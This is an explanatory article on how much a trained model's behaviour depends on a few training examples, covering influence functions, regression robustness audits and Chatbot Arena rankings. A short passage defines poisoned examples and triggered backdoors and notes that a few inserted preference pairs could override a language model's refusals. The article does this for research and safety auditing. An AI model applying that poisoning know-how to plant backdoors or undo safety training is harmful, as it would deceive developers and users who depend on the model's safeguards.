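# How sensitive a trained model's behaviour is to small changes in its training data

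## What it means for a behaviour to depend on a few training examples

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. Developers train a spam filter on thousands of emails labelled "spam" or "not spam", and a chatbot on thousands of requests with suitable replies, some of which are refusals. A model's sensitivity to its training data is how much its behaviour would differ if some of those examples had been missing or different, or if a few more had been included. Statisticians took up the question in the 1970s to find out whether a single odd observation had largely determined a fitted line. It now matters for language models too, because a chatbot learns from training examples to refuse to help with a cyberattack, and a small number of the wrong examples can sometimes undo this.

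We can count the examples a behaviour depends on only after fixing the training set, the training procedure and the definition of the behaviour. The *training set* is the list of examples. The *training procedure* is everything that turns the list into a model: the model's design, the error measure that training reduces, the order of the examples and the random starting point. A *behaviour* is a number measured on the trained model, together with a threshold. For example, one might give a chatbot 500 harmful requests, record the share it refuses, and call the behaviour reversed if that share falls below one half.

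Two training runs on identical data can produce models that disagree, because their random starting points differ. This makes it harder to tell whether removing examples changed a prediction. *Datamodels* (2022), a study of image classifiers, therefore counts an image as flipped only if models trained on the reduced data get it wrong on average over several runs.

Three numbers measure how much a behaviour depends on a few training examples. The *removal count* is the smallest number of examples whose deletion, followed by retraining, reverses the behaviour. The *alteration count* is the equivalent number for relabelling or rewriting examples, and the *insertion count* is the equivalent number for adding new ones.

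### A thousand votes

An average is one of the simplest models. Suppose 1,000 people each vote +1 or −1, "training" means taking the mean of their votes, and the behaviour of interest is whether the mean is positive or negative. If 530 people vote +1 and 470 vote −1, the positive side leads by 60 votes and the mean is 0.06.

Deleting a positive vote cuts the lead by one. Sixty deletions produce a tie and the sixty-first makes the mean negative, so the removal count is 61. Relabelling a positive vote as negative cuts the lead by two, so the alteration count is 31. Adding a negative vote cuts the lead by one, so the insertion count is also 61.

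In trained models, the number of examples that must be deleted to change a prediction can be much more than twice the number that must be relabelled. *Datamodels* measured both on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. For about half of the test images, deleting 250 or fewer well-chosen training images was enough to make the classifier get the test image wrong, while relabelling required only 35. Relabelling takes fewer images because consistent wrong labels add evidence for a particular wrong answer, whereas deletion only removes evidence for the right one. A test image with plenty of support in the training set, and so a large removal count, can therefore still be misclassified after a few training images are mislabelled.

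Everything so far assumes that someone deliberately chooses which examples to remove. Deleting 61 votes at random would almost never change the sign. A random batch would contain about 32 positive votes and 29 negative ones, so the lead would drop from 60 to about 56. Reversing the result would require all 61 to be positive, which has a probability of roughly 3 in a billion billion.

This is why ordinary error bars are no guide to a removal count. A standard error measures how far the mean would typically move if one drew a fresh sample of voters, and it shrinks as the sample grows. With a thousand votes split 53 to 47, the mean of 0.06 was about 1.9 standard errors above zero. With a million votes and the same split, it is 60 standard errors above zero, yet deleting 60,001 positive votes, still 6% of the data, makes the mean negative. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick,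 Giordano and Meager, 2021) shows that this holds well beyond averages. In an ordinary regression, the worst-case effect of deleting a fixed fraction of the data does not fade as the data set grows, even when the statistical model is exactly right.

A small removal count does not mean that a behaviour will fail, because the examples lost in practice may not be the ones whose removal would do the most damage. But real omissions are seldom random either. Broderick and colleagues point to survey respondents who refuse to answer or cannot be found, and a filter that drops every page from one website also removes examples that have something in common. When examples are inserted or altered, an adversary may be choosing them.

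### What a search finds and what a proof rules out

For votes, the removal count is simple arithmetic because every positive vote is worth the same. Training examples can't be counted this way, because a model may be unaffected by the loss of either of two near-duplicates but change if both are removed. The only fully general method is to delete every possible subset, retraining and checking the model each time. Broderick and colleagues calculate that testing all of the roughly 1.05 billion ways to delete 4 points from a data set of 400 would take over 33 years at one second per analysis. The number of ways to delete 61 votes from 1,000 has 99 digits.

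So researchers estimate which examples matter most and use those estimates to search for the *most influential set*, the set of k examples whose removal changes the chosen quantity most. The set they find may not be the most influential one, so a set whose removal reverses the behaviour gives only an upper bound on the removal count. For example, if deleting a particular 200 examples and retraining reverses the behaviour, the removal count is at most 200, but it could be 12 if the search missed a smaller set.

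Such a bound can be loose. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for sets of training examples whose removal would flip single predictions of simple text classifiers. On movie reviews, with word counts as the input, their first algorithm returned sets of 247 training reviews on average. An improved search algorithm returned sets of 151 on average for the same reviews and classifier. In one case, the classifier had wrongly labelled a favourable review as negative, and deleting one superficially similar training review would have corrected it. The removal count there is exactly 1, since nothing smaller is possible.

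Retraining is an essential part of the method. On a collection of tweets, using features from the language model BERT, the improved algorithm proposed a reversing set for 90% of the test cases, but only 68% flipped after retraining. When a proposed set fails to flip a prediction, its size does not bound the number of training examples the prediction depends on.

Failing to find such a set is not evidence that none exists. On student essays, the same algorithm found a set for only about one test case in ten, but deleting every training essay with the predicted grade would almost certainly have flipped the other predictions too. A successful search also does not identify a unique set of responsible examples. Yang and colleagues note that several different sets may each reverse the same prediction, and in the vote example, removing any 61 of the 530 positive votes reverses the result.

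A lower bound on the count requires a proof. A *certificate* is a proof that no change to k or fewer examples can reverse the behaviour, so the count is at least k + 1. In the vote example, the lead is 60 and each deletion cuts it by at most 1, so no 60 deletions can make the mean negative. Since 61 deletions can, the count is exactly 61. For neural networks, the upper and lower bounds are usually far apart, although some training methods are designed to make a certificate possible. A certificate also covers only the kind of change it specifies. The proof for deletions doesn't apply to relabelling, where 31 changes are enough to reverse the result because each one cuts the lead by 2.

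### The influence function

Most searches for influential training examples start from an *influence function*, a first-order estimate of how a model quantity changes when one example gets slightly more or less weight. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the idea from statistics to modern machine learning.

Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$, a measure of how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on it. Suppose training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$ over the $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The new optimum $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ minimises $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$, so the gradient vanishes there:

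$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

Write $\Delta=\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta$ and expand around $\hat\theta$, where $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$. To first order this leaves $H\Delta+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\approx 0$, in which $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. Hence $\Delta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. If $f(\theta)$ is the behaviour, the chain rule gives its rate of change:

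$$\left.\frac{df}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The last factor, the example's own gradient, is the direction in parameter space along which its loss rises fastest. It is close to zero for examples the model already fits well, so they have little influence. The first factor is the gradient of the behaviour, which shows which parameters the behaviour depends on. The middle factor is the inverse Hessian, which Koh and Liang describe as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. If the rest of the data leaves the loss nearly flat in some direction, one example can shift the parameters a long way in that direction. The minus sign is there because giving an example more weight moves the parameters to lower its loss.

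Deleting an example corresponds to a weight of $\epsilon=-1/n$, and adding one corresponds to $\epsilon=+1/n$. To estimate the effect of altering an example, Koh and Liang subtract the influence of the old version from that of the new one and divide by $n$.

The votes make a good test because the right answers are already known. Let the loss on a vote $v$ be $\frac{1}{2}(v-\theta)^2$, so that the mean vote minimises the average loss. The Hessian is 1, the gradient of the behaviour is 1, and a positive vote has gradient 0.06 − 1 = −0.94. Its influence is 0.94, so deleting it should lower the mean by 0.00094. Dividing 0.06 by 0.00094 gives an estimate of 64 deletions to reverse the sign. The same calculation for the other two changes gives the rest of the table.

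| Change to the votes | Exact count | Count by influence function |
|---|---|---|
| Delete positive votes | 61 | 64 |
| Relabel positive votes as negative | 31 | 31 |
| Add negative votes | 61 | 57 |

The errors come from assuming that every change has the same effect as the first. Each deletion leaves fewer votes, so the next deletion has a larger effect, while each insertion adds to the total and makes the next insertion matter less. The estimate is too high in one row and too low in another, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

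Broderick and colleagues approximate the most influential set of k data points with little compute. They fit the model once, compute one score per data point, sort the scores, and take the top k. Refitting once without those points then shows the actual effect of deleting them. They call the result an exact lower bound on the sensitivity of the analysis. It also gives an upper bound on the number of removals needed to reverse the conclusion, because if deleting these k points reverses it, the smallest number that would do so is at most k.

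The derivation assumed that training reaches the minimum of a smooth, strictly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. Logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large parameters meets this condition, and Koh and Liang found that the predicted and actual effects of deleting single examples matched closely there. Neural networks don't meet it, and their Hessian may have no inverse because the loss can be completely flat in some directions. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, follow the usual remedy of replacing the Hessian with a related matrix that never has negative curvature and adding a small constant along its diagonal ("damping"). They also store compressed gradients, because one example's gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters fills 16 gigabytes. Each of these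 steps moves the score further from the quantity in the derivation, and influence scores can pick the wrong examples on language models.

### Where the examples enter a language model

Developers build a language model in stages, so a count of training examples means little without the stage it applies to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the standard outline. Developers first train the model on an enormous quantity of text and other material, which produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. This stage is called *pretraining*. Post-training then adapts the base model to its purpose. It often begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which is further training on example prompts paired with the responses the developer wants.

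*Preference training* uses *preference pairs*, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one preferred and one rejected. A method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a sense of scale because its makers published the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), followed by further base training and then SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The SFT set for the Instruct version holds 2,152,112 examples and the preference set 259,922 pairs, according to *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026). *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready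 Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that 26,706 of those pairs, or 10.3%, are safety data, which train the model to refuse dangerous requests while still answering harmless questions that contain alarming words. A hundred examples would be 0.4% of the safety pairs and 0.005% of the SFT set. Testing every possible small subset is infeasible, because there are about 4 × 10⁴⁷ ways to choose ten pairs from the full preference set.

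Later training stages can also strengthen or weaken behaviour learned in earlier ones. On the safety tests that Ettinger and colleagues ran, the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 92.1 after SFT, 88.9 after DPO and 89.5 at the end of training. An experimenter who deletes SFT examples therefore has to say whether they reran the later stages before measuring the behaviour.

Insertion counts matter most where outsiders can contribute data, as they can to any corpus collected from the web. A *poisoned example* is one that someone adds or alters to produce an unwanted behaviour. The aim is often a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the *trigger*. The trigger might be an odd string of characters that no ordinary user would type, so the model passes normal tests and misbehaves only for someone who knows the string. A backdoor's effectiveness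 is usually measured by the *attack success rate*, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears.

### Why the number matters for safety

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, lists the removal count among its open problems. Its *Learning Theory* agenda asks whether anyone can identify the smallest subset of the data whose removal would suppress a specific harmful capability or promote a safety property. UK AISI reasons that data is the most accessible way to influence what a model learns. A developer who could predict that a given body of text reliably produces a given behaviour could act before training instead of testing for the damage afterwards. UK AISI thinks this kind of understanding is probably necessary for high assurance that a training method will produce safe systems.

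A behaviour's dependence on a few examples can be useful or risky, depending on the behaviour. If a model's knowledge of how to make a nerve agent depends on 300 documents, a developer can delete them from the training data. But if its refusals depend on 300 examples, a careless filter or a corrupted file could remove those examples, and nobody may notice until someone makes a request the model should refuse. A behaviour that survives the removal of many examples may still be easy to change by adding a few. For instance, refusals that depend on tens of thousands of overlapping pairs could survive the deletion of thousands, yet be overridden by a much smaller number of new pairs that reward compliance.

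## Regression studies reversed by deleting a few observations

Economists use linear regression to estimate how much an outcome changes with one input when the other inputs stay fixed. The model predicts the outcome as a weighted sum of the inputs, and *ordinary least squares* picks the weights, or coefficients, that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors. A study's conclusion often depends on the sign of one coefficient, so the conclusion's removal count is the number of observations a researcher must delete to change that sign. More is known about removal counts for linear regression than for any other kind of model, because refitting takes a fraction of a second and the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, as the influence function assumes.

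Two studies have become standard test cases. The *Cash Transfers* data come from Progresa, a Mexican aid programme that paid poor households in 320 randomly chosen villages, with 186 other villages for comparison. Angelucci and De Giorgi (2009) asked whether the money also helped non-poor households in the aided villages, which received none of it. They ran separate regressions for poor and non-poor households in three survey periods, numbered 8, 9 and 10. In periods 9 and 10, non-poor households in the aided villages consumed an estimated 23 and 21 pesos more than those in the comparison villages, against an average of about 220 pesos.

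The *Nightlights* data come from Martinez (2022), who tested whether autocracies exaggerate their economic growth. Satellites measure how brightly a country is lit at night, which tracks real economic activity, so official GDP that grows faster than the lights is suspicious. The regression uses 3,895 observations, each for one country in one year, and has more than 200 coefficients, most of them for individual countries and years. Martinez concluded from a single coefficient of 0.021 that autocracies overstate growth by 35%.

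### Score, delete, refit

Broderick and colleagues call their method the approximate maximum influence perturbation (AMIP). It is easiest to follow after adjusting the outcome and the input of interest for all the other inputs, which leaves one number $x_i$ and one number $y_i$ per observation. The coefficient is then

$$b=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

Let $r_i=y_i-bx_i$ be the residual, the part of the outcome that the fit misses. With squared error as the loss, the influence function gives each observation the score

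$$s_i=\frac{x_i r_i}{\sum_j x_j^2},$$

which estimates how far $b$ falls if that observation goes. A high score takes both an unusual input and an outcome that the fit misses in the direction that props up $b$.

If $b$ is positive, the researcher adds up the scores from the highest down until the total exceeds $b$, then deletes those observations and refits to check that the coefficient turns negative. To change the statistical significance instead of the sign, the researcher replaces $b$ with one end of its confidence interval and scores the observations for that endpoint.

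In Cash Transfers, deleting 21 of 3,769 non-poor households in period 9, or 26 of 4,191 in period 10, makes the estimated effect on non-poor households negative. Deleting about 0.6% of the data therefore reverses the conclusion that these neighbours of the recipients gained. The results for poor households, who received the money, are much more robust. The method deletes between 225 and 570 of roughly 10,000 households to reverse them.

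In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Freund and Hopkins (2023) ran the method on Nightlights with their own code, and it deleted 136 observations, or 3.5%. Martinez had reported about 5% using the same method. Freund and Hopkins suspect that better numerical stability explains the difference.

In a Mexican trial of microcredit (small loans to people whom banks don't usually serve), deleting one household out of more than 16,500 changes whether the estimated effect on profits is positive or negative. Other results that Broderick and colleagues examined held even with 5% or 10% of the data deleted. Researchers have since applied the same method to the human votes used to rank language models.

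Broderick and colleagues trace the differences to a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the size of the coefficient, and the noise is its standard error multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$, a product that does not shrink as the sample grows. In a regression, the noise is large when the residuals vary a lot compared with the input.

### Why summed scores can mislead

Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give the exact fall in $b$ when a set $S$ goes, provided the adjustment for the other inputs stays as it was:

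$$b-b_{-S}=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}x_i r_i}{\sum_{i\notin S}x_i^2}.$$

The summed scores have the same numerator as the exact change, but they divide by $\sum x_i^2$ over all the data instead of over only the observations that remain. An observation's share of that total is its *leverage*, $h$. Deleting one observation changes the coefficient by its score divided by $1-h$, and *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) notes that the same correction applies with any number of inputs. The correction hardly matters when $h$ is 0.001, but when $h$ is 0.99 the score is too small by a factor of 100.

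*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example with 1,000 points scattered around a line of slope −1 and one added point at $x=y=1{,}000{,}000$. Deleting the added point changes the fitted slope from nearly +1 to nearly −1, yet the point's residual is almost zero because it pulls the fitted line so close to itself.

In a simpler version without an intercept, the outlier's $x_i r_i$ is about 2,000. Dividing by the full total of $10^{12}$ predicts a fall of 0.000000002, while dividing by the 1,000 or so that remains after the deletion gives the true fall of 2. The actual experiment included an intercept, and there AMIP chose to delete one of the ordinary points, which left the sign unchanged. Refitting showed that this choice had failed, but not that deleting a different single point would have reversed the sign.

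Correcting each score for leverage solves this case, but not the problem of *masking*, in which observations hide one another's effect. Huang and colleagues put ten outliers in a cluster beside 1,000 ordinary points. The slope was 0.52 with the cluster and −0.99 without it. Removing any one outlier doesn't change the slope much, because the other nine remain. Even when they calculated the effect of each single deletion exactly, choosing points by adding up these effects selected a mixture of outliers and ordinary points, and deleting that mixture did not reverse the sign of the slope.

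If two identical observations each have a leverage of 0.4, deleting both has six times the effect of deleting one, while adding their individual effects predicts only twice the effect. This is because deleting the second copy doubles the numerator in the formula for the effect and reduces the denominator from 0.6 to 0.2. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They also describe cancellation, where deleting a second observation undoes part of the effect of deleting the first.

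A greedy search handles many of these cases. It deletes the most influential observation, refits, recomputes the effect of each remaining observation, and repeats. Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma proposed this method in 2021, and it was the only one that passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests. For Nightlights it cuts the number of deletions from 136 to 110. But it can't undo an early choice, so it misses the best set of ten observations when that set doesn't contain the best single observation.

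### Newton steps

The wrong denominator has a more general form. The influence function uses the Hessian of the full data set, which in the one-input case is just $\sum x_i^2$ over everything. A *Newton step* uses the Hessian of the data that remain:

$$\hat\theta_{-S}\approx\hat\theta+H_{-S}^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta),$$

where $H_{-S}$ is the Hessian of the summed loss without $S$. For least squares this is exact, because the loss is quadratic and one Newton step lands on the minimum of a quadratic.

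For other convex models, the Newton step is an approximation. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) estimates its error for logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, with normally distributed inputs. Suppose the model has $d$ parameters and we delete $k$ of the $n$ observations, with $d$ and $k$ both much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. For the worst choice of observations, the Newton step differs from the retrained parameters by about $(k^2+kd)/n^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The gap between the Newton and influence function estimates is about $(k^2+\sqrt{k}\,d^{3/2})/n^2$.

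With 100 parameters and 4 deletions, those numerators are 416 and 2,016, so the influence estimate's error is roughly five times as large if the constants are similar. Once $k$ is much larger than $d$, the $k^2$ term dominates both expressions, so the other estimate's worst-case advantage is no longer clear.

The extra accuracy takes more computing time, because each candidate set needs its own Newton step, while all the influence scores can be computed from one inverse Hessian. The formula also only evaluates a set that someone has already chosen, and there are still far too many sets to try them all.

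### Finding the most influential set exactly

Konrad and Kuschnig avoid that search when one coefficient is at stake. Their starting point is the exact formula above. For some target $\eta$, deleting $S$ lowers $b$ by more than $\eta$ exactly when

$$\sum_{i\in S}x_i r_i-\eta\sum_{i\notin S}x_i^2>0.$$

The left side equals $\sum_{i\in S}(x_i r_i+\eta x_i^2)$ minus a constant, so for a given $\eta$ the best set of size $k$ is the $k$ observations with the highest values of $x_i r_i+\eta x_i^2$.

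The algorithm begins with $\eta=0$, which reproduces the influence ranking. It calculates exactly how far deleting the top $k$ would lower $b$, sets $\eta$ to that amount, ranks the observations again, and repeats until the set no longer changes. The added term moves high-leverage observations up the ranking. In timing tests the algorithm took a median of three rounds and never more than six, and it found the best 100,000 observations to delete out of a million in under 0.2 seconds. It also matched exhaustive search in every small problem where Konrad and Kuschnig could run that search.

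They then traced the exact sets for seven microcredit trials. The best set of size $k+1$ often did not contain the best set of size $k$, which a greedy search can't handle. The greedy set was usually still nearly as influential. In the Mongolian trial, however, one early wrong choice by the greedy search meant that the gap in influence between its sets and the best ones kept growing with $k$.

Because the sets are optimal, if deleting the best set of size $k$ doesn't reverse the sign, no other set of that size will. This is proven only for the case where the adjustment for other inputs stays fixed. Rerunning the whole regression after deleting country-years from Nightlights also re-estimates the coefficients for countries and years, so the proof doesn't apply to that study.

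### Proving that no smaller set exists

In *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) gave the first algorithms with guarantees for the full problem. They let each observation keep any weight between 0 and 1, and look for the smallest total weight whose removal brings the coefficient to zero. Deleting an observation means giving it weight 0, so a lower bound on this total is also a lower bound on the number of observations that must be deleted.

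The problem is hard because the weights and the regression coefficients depend on each other. But for a fixed candidate set of coefficients, requiring them to be the least-squares solution gives a set of linear equations in the weights, and a linear program finds the least weight to remove. One of their algorithms tries a grid of candidates to get upper bounds, and another divides the candidates into regions to get lower bounds. On a data set of Boston house prices, they certified that some conclusions survive the loss of half the data.

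The number of candidates grows rapidly as inputs are added. Moitra and Rohatgi prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that any exact algorithm has a running time whose exponent grows with the number of inputs. Their own bounds only cover regressions with up to about three inputs.

Freund and Hopkins found an exact shortcut for the simplest trials, where the only input is whether a person received the treatment. The coefficient is then the treated group's average minus the untreated group's average. For a given number of deletions from each group, the coefficient falls most if one deletes the treated people with the highest outcomes and the untreated people with the lowest. For each $k$, the algorithm checks every way of splitting $k$ deletions between the groups, and if no split reverses the sign, no set of $k$ deletions can.

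This determined the removal count for all seven microcredit trials: 1 in both Ethiopia and Mexico, 6 in India, 9 in the Philippines, 11 in Morocco, 13 in Bosnia and 15 in Mongolia. AMIP had given a count that was one too high for Bosnia and Mongolia, while the greedy search had given the correct count for all seven.

Freund and Hopkins had no useful lower bound for studies with many inputs, but they showed that a study without one can overstate how robust its result is. A study of incarceration in the American South reported, based on an AMIP search, that changing its result would require deleting at least 19% of its data. Freund and Hopkins found that deleting 28 of the 504 observations, under 6%, was enough.

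In *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) gave the first certificates for studies of this size. They split the effect of deleting a set of observations into a first-order part, the sum of the influence scores, and a remainder that comes from the changing denominator. Sorting the scores gives the largest possible first-order part for any number of deletions $k$. They then compute an upper bound on the remainder for all sets of that size. If the largest first-order part and this bound together are too small to bring the coefficient to zero, no set of $k$ deletions can do so.

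If a deleted set contains every observation from one country, the regression has no data left to estimate that country's coefficient, and the general bound becomes useless. A second algorithm, OHARE, avoids this by tracking deletions category by category. It took 25 seconds on Nightlights. The table shows the results. In each row, the true removal count lies between the value in the last column and the smaller of the two values before it.

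| Regression | Observations | Deleted by AMIP | Deleted by greedy search | Certified minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-poor, period 8 | 4,543 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Non-poor, period 9 | 3,769 | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Non-poor, period 10 | 4,191 | 26 | 26 | 20 |
| Poor, period 8 | 10,781 | 225 | 224 | 119 |
| Poor, period 9 | 9,489 | 321 | 314 | 126 |
| Poor, period 10 | 10,368 | 570 | 555 | 178 |
| Nightlights | 3,895 | 136 | 110 | 29 |

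For non-poor households, the upper and lower bounds on the number of deletions needed nearly match, so the results are fragile, but no more so than the searches suggested. Reversing the Nightlights result could take anywhere from 29 to 110 deletions. Reversing the period 8 estimate takes only five, but that estimate, a fall of 5.5 pesos, was not statistically significant in the first place.

### When least squares is provably stable

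In *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025) ask whether this fragility is typical. They assume that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, that inputs and outcomes have light tails (extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution), and that the inputs are well-conditioned (no input is nearly a linear combination of the others). They do not assume that the true relationship is linear.

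Under these assumptions, they prove that deleting any $k$ observations moves the whole vector of $p$ coefficients by at most a constant times

$$\frac{k}{n}\log\frac{en}{k}+\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{kp\log\frac{en}{k}}$$

with high probability. This goes to zero whenever $k$ is much smaller than $n$, even if an adversary picks the observations. If $k$ is a fixed share of $n$, they prove the opposite for a linear model with normally distributed inputs: some set of that size always moves the coefficients by an amount that doesn't shrink as the data grow. That agrees with what Broderick and colleagues had found.

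Combining this with the number of coefficients gives four regimes. "Accurate" here means that the full-data estimate converges to the best linear predictor as $n$ grows.

| Deletions $k$ | Coefficients $p$ | Stable to deletion | Accurate on the full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much smaller than $n$ | Much smaller than $n$ | Yes | Yes |
| Much smaller than $n$ | Proportional to $n$ | Yes | No |
| Proportional to $n$ | Much smaller than $n$ | No | Yes |
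| Proportional to $n$ | Proportional to $n$ | No | No |

When the number of coefficients $p$ is proportional to the number of observations $n$, the estimate is wrong because there are too many coefficients for the noise to average out, but deleting any small set of observations barely changes it. The theorems require $p$ to stay below $n$, so they don't cover models with more parameters than training examples.

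Least squares has an estimation error of about $\sqrt{p/n}$. To find how many deletions do no more damage than that, we can set $(k/n)\log n$ equal to $\sqrt{p/n}$, which gives $k=\sqrt{np}/\log n$. For $n=10{,}000$ and $p=100$, that is 1,000 divided by 9.2, or about 109 deletions, roughly 1% of the data. Ignoring constants, the bound on the damage at that point is 0.06 + 0.025 = 0.085, just under the estimation error of 0.1. Azar and colleagues show only that staying well below this number of deletions is sufficient, so more deletions might also be harmless.

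The theorem limits how far a coefficient can move, but even a small move can change the sign of a coefficient close to zero, so the theorem is compatible with the reversed studies. Suppose there are 10,000 observations with no outliers or other faults, the input and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 0.02, two standard errors above zero. Azar and colleagues' formula implies that deleting about 0.4% of the data can shift the estimate by 0.02. Some 40 deletions would therefore reverse a statistically significant result.

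### Heavy tails, correlated samples and the Huber loss

Azar and colleagues argue that the two famous cases break their assumptions. In Cash Transfers, the outcomes have heavy tails. The greedy search deletes 26 non-poor households in period 10. These households consumed 2,154 pesos on average, against 217 for the whole group, and one consumed 7,470, about 27 standard deviations above the mean.

The observations in Nightlights are not independent, because a country's figures are similar in neighbouring years. The 110 deleted country-years cluster in a few countries and at the beginning and end of the period, so deleting them is closer to dropping stretches of several countries' histories than to dropping 110 separate pieces of evidence.

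As a remedy they try the *Huber loss*, a standard tool for data with outliers. For a residual $z$ and a chosen threshold $\tau$, it is

$$h_\tau(z)=\begin{cases} z^2/2 & |z|\le\tau,\\ \tau(|z|-\tau/2) & |z|>\tau.\end{cases}$$

The loss is quadratic for residuals up to $\tau$ in size, as in least squares, and linear for larger ones. An observation's influence on the fit therefore stops increasing once its residual exceeds $\tau$ in size.

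With the Huber loss, the greedy search has to delete 124 non-poor households instead of 21 in period 9, and 162 instead of 26 in period 10. For poor households, the numbers rise from 224 to 570, from 314 to 817, and from 555 to 1,145. The insignificant estimate for non-poor households in period 8 still flips after five deletions. For Nightlights, the number rises from 110 to 170. Azar and colleagues saw no such benefit on light-tailed simulated data. All of these deletion counts are upper bounds from a search, and nobody has certified the Huber results.

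Their diagnosis of Cash Transfers is convincing but incomplete. Broderick and colleagues had already reported that trimming outliers from the outcomes in those data does not necessarily make the results less sensitive. The Huber loss also lowers the estimated effect on non-poor households, from 23 to 11 pesos in period 9 and from 21 to 13 in period 10. With skewed data, it estimates something closer to the effect on a typical household than to the effect on average consumption. If a policymaker cares about the average, the households that spend thousands of pesos belong in it, and the conclusion does depend on a couple of dozen of them.

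### The breakdown point

Robust statistics measures how much bad data a method can tolerate by its *breakdown point*, the smallest share of observations that an adversary must replace with arbitrary values to push an estimate as far as they like. For an average of $n$ observations it is $1/n$, since a single large enough value can move the average any distance. For a median it is about one half, because the middle value stays within the range of the unaltered data until the adversary controls half of the observations.

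Unlike the breakdown point, the removal count assumes an adversary who can only delete real observations, not invent values, and who only needs to push the result past a threshold, not to infinity. The breakdown point is therefore mostly a property of the method, while the removal count depends on the particular conclusion and data set. Least squares has a breakdown point of $1/n$ in every row of the table of certificates, yet the greedy search needed from 5 to 555 deletions.

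A high breakdown point doesn't guarantee a high removal count either. If 501 numbers are positive and 500 are negative, the median is positive, but deleting two positive numbers makes it negative. Moitra and Rohatgi add that the observations driving a conclusion need not be outliers, and that deleting an outlier that pulls against the conclusion strengthens it.

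## Language model rankings changed by deleting a few votes

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read replies from two unnamed language models, and vote for the better reply or call a tie. The votes produce a public ranking that leading developers use to evaluate their models. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this ranking with the score, delete and refit method from the regression studies. In a public set of 57,477 votes, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top two places, and deleting two votes (0.003%) swapped them.

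### One score per model

The ranking comes from the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking anything that people compare in pairs. It gives each language model $i$ a single score $\theta_i$, and the probability of a win depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

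The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Equal scores give each model a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives the stronger model a 73% chance. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Chatbot Arena counts each win or loss twice and treats a tie as one win plus one loss. It then rescales the scores so that a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

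The model scores come from a logistic regression in which each vote is one observation, so the loss is bowl-shaped and influence scores are fairly reliable. A vote's influence is proportional to the gap between its outcome and the probability the fitted scores gave that outcome, so upsets matter most. Suppose a model has 1,000 votes and a 75% chance of winning a typical one. If we hold the other models' scores fixed, deleting a loss to an opponent it had a 95% chance of beating raises its score by about $0.95/(1000\times0.75\times0.25)=0.005$, or 0.9 points on Arena's scale. Deleting a win over the same opponent lowers it by only 0.05 points. Deleting two such losses could therefore close a gap of nearly two points.

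### Reducing a ranking to pairs

The set of top $k$ models changes only if some model inside it falls below some model outside it. With 20 models and $k=5$, there are 5 × 15 = 75 such pairs to check. For each pair, the search can handle the sign of $\theta_i-\theta_j$ in the same way as the sign of a regression coefficient.

The search checks one pair of models at a time, starting with the pair whose scores are closest. For each pair it applies the score, delete and refit steps, and it can delete votes between any two models. It stops as soon as a pair has swapped places. On about 50,000 votes, checking both first place and the top five took under three minutes on a personal computer.

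The refit guarantees that every reported flip is real. Huang and colleagues checked first place in nine data sets, and deleting the votes picked by the search changed the leader in all nine. But the search can miss flips when votes mask one another's effects, because it adds up each vote's separate effect. They did not try the greedy search.

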